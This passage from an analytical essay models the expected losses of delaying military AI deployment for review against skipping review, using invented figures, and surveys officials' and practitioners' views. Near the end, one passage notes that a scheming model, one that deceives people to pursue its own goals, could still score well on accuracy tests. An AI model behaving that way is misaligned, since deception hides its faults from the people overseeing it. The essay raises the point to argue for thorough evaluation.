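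A slowdown can also create a danger that grows over time. If the world's computing power doubles every six months, developers would have 16 times as much at the end of a two-year freeze on training. If the agreement collapsed, they could make several years' progress very quickly, and whoever broke it first would have an advantage. The AI Futures Project includes "mutually assured compute destruction" in its international plan because of this risk. A domestic slowdown of a few months would create much less of it.

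Opponents of pacing could still accept preparations that don't reduce the lead. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. The Institute for Progress, where Fist and Khan work, recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare verification measures. Governments can develop and test inspection methods while their companies continue at full speed. Without that work, a government that decided during a crisis that both sides should slow down could not quickly check whether its rival had done so.

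## Comparing the two expected losses

Until governments agree to slow down together, each has to decide how long to check its own systems before using them. An expected-loss calculation, which multiplies the chance of each harm by its size, can show which assumptions would justify waiting and which hurrying. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) uses this method, which is standard in security economics, to model companies that risk security breaches when they deploy AI.

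### The basic calculation

Suppose a country has a 2% chance of fighting a major war in any year. Reviewing its AI systems before use leaves it with a lag that makes defeat 5 percentage points more likely, and a defeat does 100 units of harm. The expected loss from delay each year is:

0.02 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.1

Suppose also that skipping the review adds 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a serious failure that does 10 units of harm. The expected loss from skipping the review each year is:

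0.02 × 10 = 0.2

On these figures, the expected loss from skipping the review is twice that from delay. If the chance of war were 4%, the two would be equal, because the expected loss from delay would also be 0.04 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.2. Above 4%, delay is worse.

All of these numbers are invented, and the answer would also change if the lag raised the chance of defeat by more than 10 percentage points or if a failure did less than 5 units of harm. A failure could easily do less than that, since ten units is a tenth of the harm of losing a major war, and most military accidents, including the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, do far less harm.

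The calculation also assumes that the force is always behind, because every new system has to wait for review. The loss from a single review is much smaller. If the review takes three months and the system then stays in use for four years, the expected loss from the delay is 0.025 units in total, compared with 0.8 from skipping the review. This makes a strong case for reviewing a missile that will stay the same for years, but a weaker one for repeating a three-month review each time a supplier updates a language model.

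### Changing the assumptions

| Assumption | Yearly loss from delay | Yearly loss from skipping review | Which is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic calculation | 0.1 | 0.2 | Skipping review |
| Chance of war is 4% | 0.2 | 0.2 | Equal |
| Chance of war is 6% | 0.3 | 0.2 | Delay |
| Lag also raises the chance of war from 2% to 3% | 0.35 | 0.2 | Delay |
| Skipping review adds a 0.1% chance of catastrophe | 0.1 | 1.2 | Skipping review |

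If failures happen only in war, the chance of war multiplies both losses equally, so it is enough to compare the losses in a single war. The expected loss from a lag is 5 units per war (5% of 100), so skipping the review is worse only if it raises the chance of a 10-unit failure by more than 50 percentage points. The harm could also come from many small errors. In the earlier example of 13,000 targets, hurried reviewers let through 104 more wrong strikes than careful ones. Together, those strikes would do as much harm as the lag if each did about 0.05 units of harm, or one two-thousandth of the harm of a defeat.

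The expected loss from delay is much larger if a visible lag tempts a rival to attack. Suppose the country would lose 20% of major wars without the lag and 25% with it. If the lag also raises the yearly chance of war from 2% to 3%, the expected loss from defeat rises from 0.4 to 0.75, so delay adds 0.35. A rise from 2% to just 2.4% would make the loss from delay equal to the loss from skipping the review. But hasty adoption can also make war more likely, for example by giving a rival less time to check a false alarm. If it too raised the yearly chance of war from 2% to 2.4%, the loss from skipping the review would increase by 0.08. Both figures are too low because they count only defeats, and even a war that a country wins does a lot of harm.

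A small chance of catastrophe outweighs everything else in the table. If skipping the review adds a 0.1% yearly chance of an event that does 1,000 units of harm, it adds 1 unit to the expected loss. The chance of a major war would then have to reach 24% a year before the expected loss from delay was as large. However, only the chance that the country itself adds should count. In the race models, a competitor that holds back removes only part of the danger, because its rivals can still cause the catastrophe.

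Leaders may also judge these quantities differently once fighting starts. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that even wars without great powers could push governments to put misaligned AI into command, logistics and intelligence too soon, because conflict makes delay more harmful. The argument depends on leaders fearing misalignment less than losing. The paper recognises that they might instead become more cautious about using AI in crucial and unpredictable situations.

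### What the calculation leaves out

Both expected losses depend on how far a mistake can be reversed. A force can switch off a faulty planning tool, but it cannot undo a missile strike. Suppose a failure would do its 10 units of harm evenly over a year. Switching the system off after a month would limit the harm to about 0.8 units, and the expected loss from skipping the review would fall from 0.2 to about 0.02. If all the harm came in the first minute, switching it off later would prevent none of it. A force can also reverse a delay in adoption, provided that no war comes before it catches up.

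Hegseth's memorandum calls for rapid cycles in which "failure accelerates learning and improvement". Suppose a force that skips review finds and fixes half of its remaining faults each year. Its yearly loss then falls from 0.2 to 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, for a total of 0.375 over four years. The loss from a permanent lag is 0.4, so skipping review is slightly better over that period.

This works only if the faults appear during ordinary use and new models do not introduce new faults. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) notes that AI needs many opportunities for training, while war is rare and unpredictable, so success in peaceful commerce may be a poor guide to performance in combat. In a year of peace, a force can learn a lot about its writing assistant but very little about how its targeting software handles an enemy's decoys.

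People can also learn during a delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a 12-month safety pause in a scenario where the chance of catastrophe is otherwise 75%. If researchers keep everything they learn, pausing as soon as AI can automate coding cuts that chance by about 60 percentage points. If half of the knowledge goes out of date but safety research becomes three times as productive, waiting about nine months before pausing is slightly better, cutting the chance by 48 points instead of 45. In either case, the pause delays every later improvement by a year.

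**Harm to others.** Suppose that 8 of the 10 units of harm from a failure fall on foreign civilians. A government that counts only its own losses would put the yearly loss from skipping the review at 0.04 instead of 0.2. That is less than the expected loss of 0.1 from the lag, so it would skip the review. Counting the effects on other countries also changes the estimate for defeat. If the losing side loses 100 units and the winner gains 60, the world loses 40, and the expected loss from the lag falls from 0.1 to 0.04. Few governments would count this way, but it explains why a neutral country might want both sides to be careful even when each has good reason to hurry.

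**Attitudes to risk.** Expected loss treats a 2% chance of losing 10 units from skipping the review as twice as bad as a 0.1% yearly chance of losing 100 units in a defeat caused by the lag. Most people would accept a higher expected loss to avoid the largest losses. If a government squared each harm before multiplying it by its probability, the lag would score 10 and skipping the review 2, so aversion to large losses would favour speed. Adding the 0.1% chance of catastrophe would raise the score for skipping the review to 1,002. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, a company does best not to deploy AI at all if a breach would be severe enough relative to the company's preparedness.

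Danzig thought nobody could reliably estimate the risk of losing control, and the effect of a lag on the chance of defeat is not much easier to estimate. Suppose the estimate of each basic loss has a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten of the true figure, and is equally likely to be too high or too low, with the two errors independent. Then there is only about a 64% chance that skipping the review really is worse. A government can still use the calculation to work out what it would have to believe to justify a decision, and which number most needs further study.

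### Office tools, decision support and autonomous weapons

A government should do the calculation separately for each of the three uses of military AI. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a malfunction is likely to have much worse consequences in a system that helps select targets than in one that only transcribes archive documents, even if it is no more likely to happen. This table uses the same 2% chance of a major war as before, and its other numbers are made up.

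| Use | Yearly loss from delay | Yearly loss from skipping review | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tools | 0.022 (0.02 in wasted staff time, 0.002 from a 0.1-point rise in the chance of defeat) | 0.01 (a 20% chance of a 0.05-unit failure) | Use quickly |
| Decision-support systems | 0.06 (a 3-point rise in the chance of defeat) | 0.2 (a 20% chance of any war, then a 10% chance of a 10-unit failure) | Review first |
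| Autonomous weapons | 0.2 (a 10-point rise in the chance of defeat) | 0.3 (a 1% chance of a 20-unit failure and a 0.01% chance of catastrophe) | Review first, unless the chance of major war is above 3% |

Office tools make many mistakes. Kane and Chaudhry report that frontier models invented answers to roughly 27–85% of short factual questions on one benchmark. Fast adoption still has the lower expected loss in this row because a typical mistake does little harm and staff can correct it. The result would change for an office agent that could delete records or send secret files.

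Decision-support systems can fail even in a war that the country is very unlikely to lose. The United States was never at risk of being conquered by Iran, so a slower targeting system would not have exposed it to 100 units of harm, but wrong targets could still kill civilians. These failures can also be routine. An investigation by +972 Magazine, which Kane and Chaudhry cite, reported that Israel's Lavender system marked about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers put the error rate at 10%, which would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, and reviewers spent around 20 seconds on each case. The Israeli military disputes parts of this account.

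For autonomous weapons, both losses are large, and which is larger depends heavily on how close war is. A country already fighting a major war has a 100% chance of war, so it loses 10 units a year from the same lag. To match that loss, skipping review would have to raise the chance of a 20-unit failure by about 50 percentage points. Ukraine therefore had good reason to rush guidance modules to its drones, especially as a pilot still chose each target. A country at peace has much less reason to rush a weapon that chooses targets itself.

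### Officials who put speed first

Hegseth told the Pentagon to weigh risks "as if we were at war". In the basic calculation, this means raising the chance of war from 2% to 100%. The loss from delay then rises from 0.1 to 5, which is 25 times the loss from skipping the review. But forces at war use their weapons far more, so failures would also become more likely. Hegseth's rule makes sense for equipment that troops will need in a war that is about to start. For anything else, applying it means ignoring the low chance of war in most years, which is a large part of the case for waiting.

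Hegseth also wrote that the United States leads its adversaries in integrating AI. If he is right, a short review would usually shorten that lead without putting the country behind, and it would add less than 5 percentage points to the chance of defeat. The argument for speed is stronger where the United States is behind, as it was in cheap drones during the Iran war.

In a January speech quoted in Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treated barriers such as test and evaluation as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Delay and faulty weapons are both operational risks, but the speech does not compare them. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano (2026), of the National Defense University, report that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology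 officer, thinks the department has historically used too little AI. They also warn that competition can make institutions less willing to evaluate AI thoroughly.

Stassis (2026) reports in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* that Michael has also expressed concern about people turning models into weapons and said that AI companies are responsible for protecting their models against exploitation. That responsibility may improve the models, but if a company's safeguards fail in battle, the force still suffers the harm.

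The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* summarises a Harvard debate in which students made a more complete case for speed. The team defending the strategy argued that technological inferiority is the most dangerous risk and that moving first is the best deterrent. In the expected-loss calculation, this means that a lag raises the probability of both war and defeat, which could easily justify hurrying. The opposing team replied that speed does not produce security without governance and supply chains to support it, and the debate ended without a consensus.

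Danzig, who warned about accidents in 2018, now wants the Pentagon to move faster on AI and cybersecurity. "What they need to do is to get out of bed," he said in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. The two positions are compatible. Hackers attack military networks all the time, so a defender can't multiply the loss from delay by a 2% chance of war. If a lag adds 5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a breach, and a breach means a loss of 10 units, the expected loss from the lag is 0.5 units a year, five times that in the basic calculation.

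### Officers who urge caution

Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in May 2026 that troops "have to be very careful" about using AI to deliver lethal force. According to SecurityWeek's *As the Pentagon Pushes for Battlefield AI, Some Military Leaders Urge Caution*, he could imagine AI deciding which targets to hit, but only if people were confident it would direct violence solely where they intended. Other leaders of his command talked about using AI for administrative and routine tasks. When asked about Bradley's remarks, a Pentagon official emphasised tools that help troops find and strike targets faster.

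Bradley's position fits the table of three uses well, since it combines quick adoption in the office with care about weapons. But office and weapons uses are not always easy to separate. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, told Congress that his troops used AI "bots" during the Iran war to turn top secret intelligence into a secret version within seconds, so they could share it with drone operators. A mistake in this seemingly clerical task could expose a source or mislead the people flying armed drones, so it needs a review closer to that of a decision-support system.

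Helen Toner, who leads CSET, thinks the military is more cautious than the public believes, because commanders want to avoid friendly fire, civilian casualties and wrong targets as well as to win. Her argument is stronger for friendly fire than for civilian deaths, since commanders' caution did not prevent the strike on the school in Minab.

General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, has warned that autonomous systems will "hunt" American formations (Stassis, 2026, *US military must adapt as formations will be ‘hunted’ by autonomous systems*). If he is right, a lag in defences against drones could add well over 10 percentage points to the chance of defeat. A defence that shoots only at drones, in an area without friendly aircraft, would also do less harm when it failed than a weapon that attacks people, so it could justify a shorter review.

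### Critics of the 2026 strategy

In *The Pentagon Is Going “AI First”*, Abou-Elias and Hartung (2026) predict that Hegseth's haste will almost certainly produce flawed weapons, exorbitant prices, less accountability and a faster arms race. They also doubt that speed would bring much advantage. In Vietnam, the US Army's chief of staff expected an "electronic battlefield" of sensors to transform war, but the Viet Cong found fairly simple countermeasures. After the 1991 Gulf War, American auditors examined the claim that one laser-guided bomb could destroy one target and found that each destroyed target had taken an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions.

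If a lag adds only 1 percentage point to the chance of defeat instead of 5, the expected loss from delay is 0.02 a year, and even a minor failure can outweigh it. The historical examples give good reason to distrust large claims about new technology, but they do not show that it has almost no value. A guided bomb can fall far short of its makers' claims and still be better than an unguided one, and AI guidance has greatly increased the share of Ukrainian drones that reach their targets.

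The critics' prediction of flawed weapons is plausible, but the expected loss also depends on how much harm a flaw does. If a flaw were 90% likely each year and caused a loss of 0.1 units, the expected loss would be 0.09, slightly less than that from delay. The critics are right to include money, which the basic calculation leaves out. They cite the Army's ten-year, $5.6 billion contract with the software company Salesforce. If hasty purchases waste money that could have bought interceptors or training, they too can raise the chance of defeat.

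### Analysts who think checks speed adoption

Kane and Chaudhry argue that good tests would make adoption faster, because commanders use only systems that have passed a test they trust. Suppose an untested model is available at once but only 40% of units use it, while a tested one arrives two months later. Over the first year, the tested model gets more use if more than 48% of units adopt it, because ten months at 48% equals twelve months at 40%. In that case, skipping the test both increases failures and slows adoption.

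The evidence for this is mixed. A warship captain put off an AI update in 2024 because of doubts, and the West Point cadets relied more on an adviser when it had been tested. But civilians in the larger experiment relied on a tested adviser hardly any more than an untested one, and staff took up GenAI.mil quickly. Trust in tests probably matters more to a commander whose troops could die than to someone drafting a memo.

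Kane and Chaudhry's more practical proposal is to separate security accreditation from capability evaluation, two checks that people often confuse. Accreditation protects the host network and can take 12 to 18 months, while evaluation tests the system itself. Kane and Chaudhry would speed up accreditation through provisional approval and continuous monitoring, but never relax evaluation. If accreditation fell from 12 months to three and a two-month evaluation followed it, the total wait would fall from 14 months to five with no less testing. Quick checks such as automatic tests could shorten the wait further.

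A former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency goes further in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, calling the choice between safety and performance a "false dichotomy" and arguing that the most accurate model is also the safest. The article proposes approving models for specific tasks rather than for government use in general, which fits the case for separate calculations. But the claim about accuracy holds only when the danger is unreliability. A model that schemes, meaning it deceives people to pursue its own goals, could still score very well on accuracy, and CNAS (2026) describes such models as a new kind of insider threat.

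### What practitioners think

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, published a survey of 111 national security practitioners and experts in September 2026. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *AI and the Future of National Security* that 87% of respondents had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. IST sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and collected answers between 30 April and 15 July.

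| Preferred balance between speed and safety in AI development | Share |
|---|---|
| Strongly prioritise speed | 2% |
| Lean toward speed | 27% |
| Balanced | 38% |
| Lean toward safety | 20% |
| Strongly prioritise safety | 12% |

The two sides in these answers (32% and 29%) differ by only three or four people, so the result is better evidence that practitioners are divided than of the slight lean towards caution that IST describes. The question was also about AI development in general, so the answers do not show how many would accept Hegseth's ranking for weapons.

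Respondents worried about moving too slowly as well as too fast. When asked about the main gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% named the speed of response. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Another thought that the military that learned fastest would win even with slightly worse AI. But 62% put AI that speeds up decisions beyond human command among their top three military concerns, and about three-quarters rated testing and evaluation as effective against catastrophic risks.

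They agreed more about particular uses, and support for firm limits was highest where a mistake would be hardest to reverse. Almost all (96%) wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, 70% opposed letting AI start military actions that could escalate into war between states, and 56% wanted to prohibit lethal autonomy without human authorisation.

The most widely quoted result is that 61% put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 at or above the highest level they thought society should accept. IST defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than ten million people. Only 56 respondents gave usable answers to both questions, so the 61% is about 34 people, or 31% of the full sample. The 61% includes the 16% whose two answers fell in the same range, some of whom may have thought the risk was just below their limit. The other 45% clearly put the risk above their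 limit.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who worry about AI. All respondents were based in the United States, and everyone saw the answer options in the same order, which may have favoured those near the top. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, supported the survey. Chaudhry works there and IST thanks him for his help, so the survey and his article with Kane are not fully independent evidence.

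The survey gives a rough check on the 0.1% chance of catastrophe used in the calculation. The most common estimate was 1% to just under 5% by 2050, or about 0.04–0.2% a year, but this covers every way AI could cause a catastrophe anywhere in the world. If one country's decision to skip military reviews accounted for a tenth of that risk, it would add 0.004–0.02% a year, or 0.04–0.2 units of expected loss. That is about the same size as the two losses in the basic calculation, and far below the 1 unit from the 0.1% chance, which outweighed them both.
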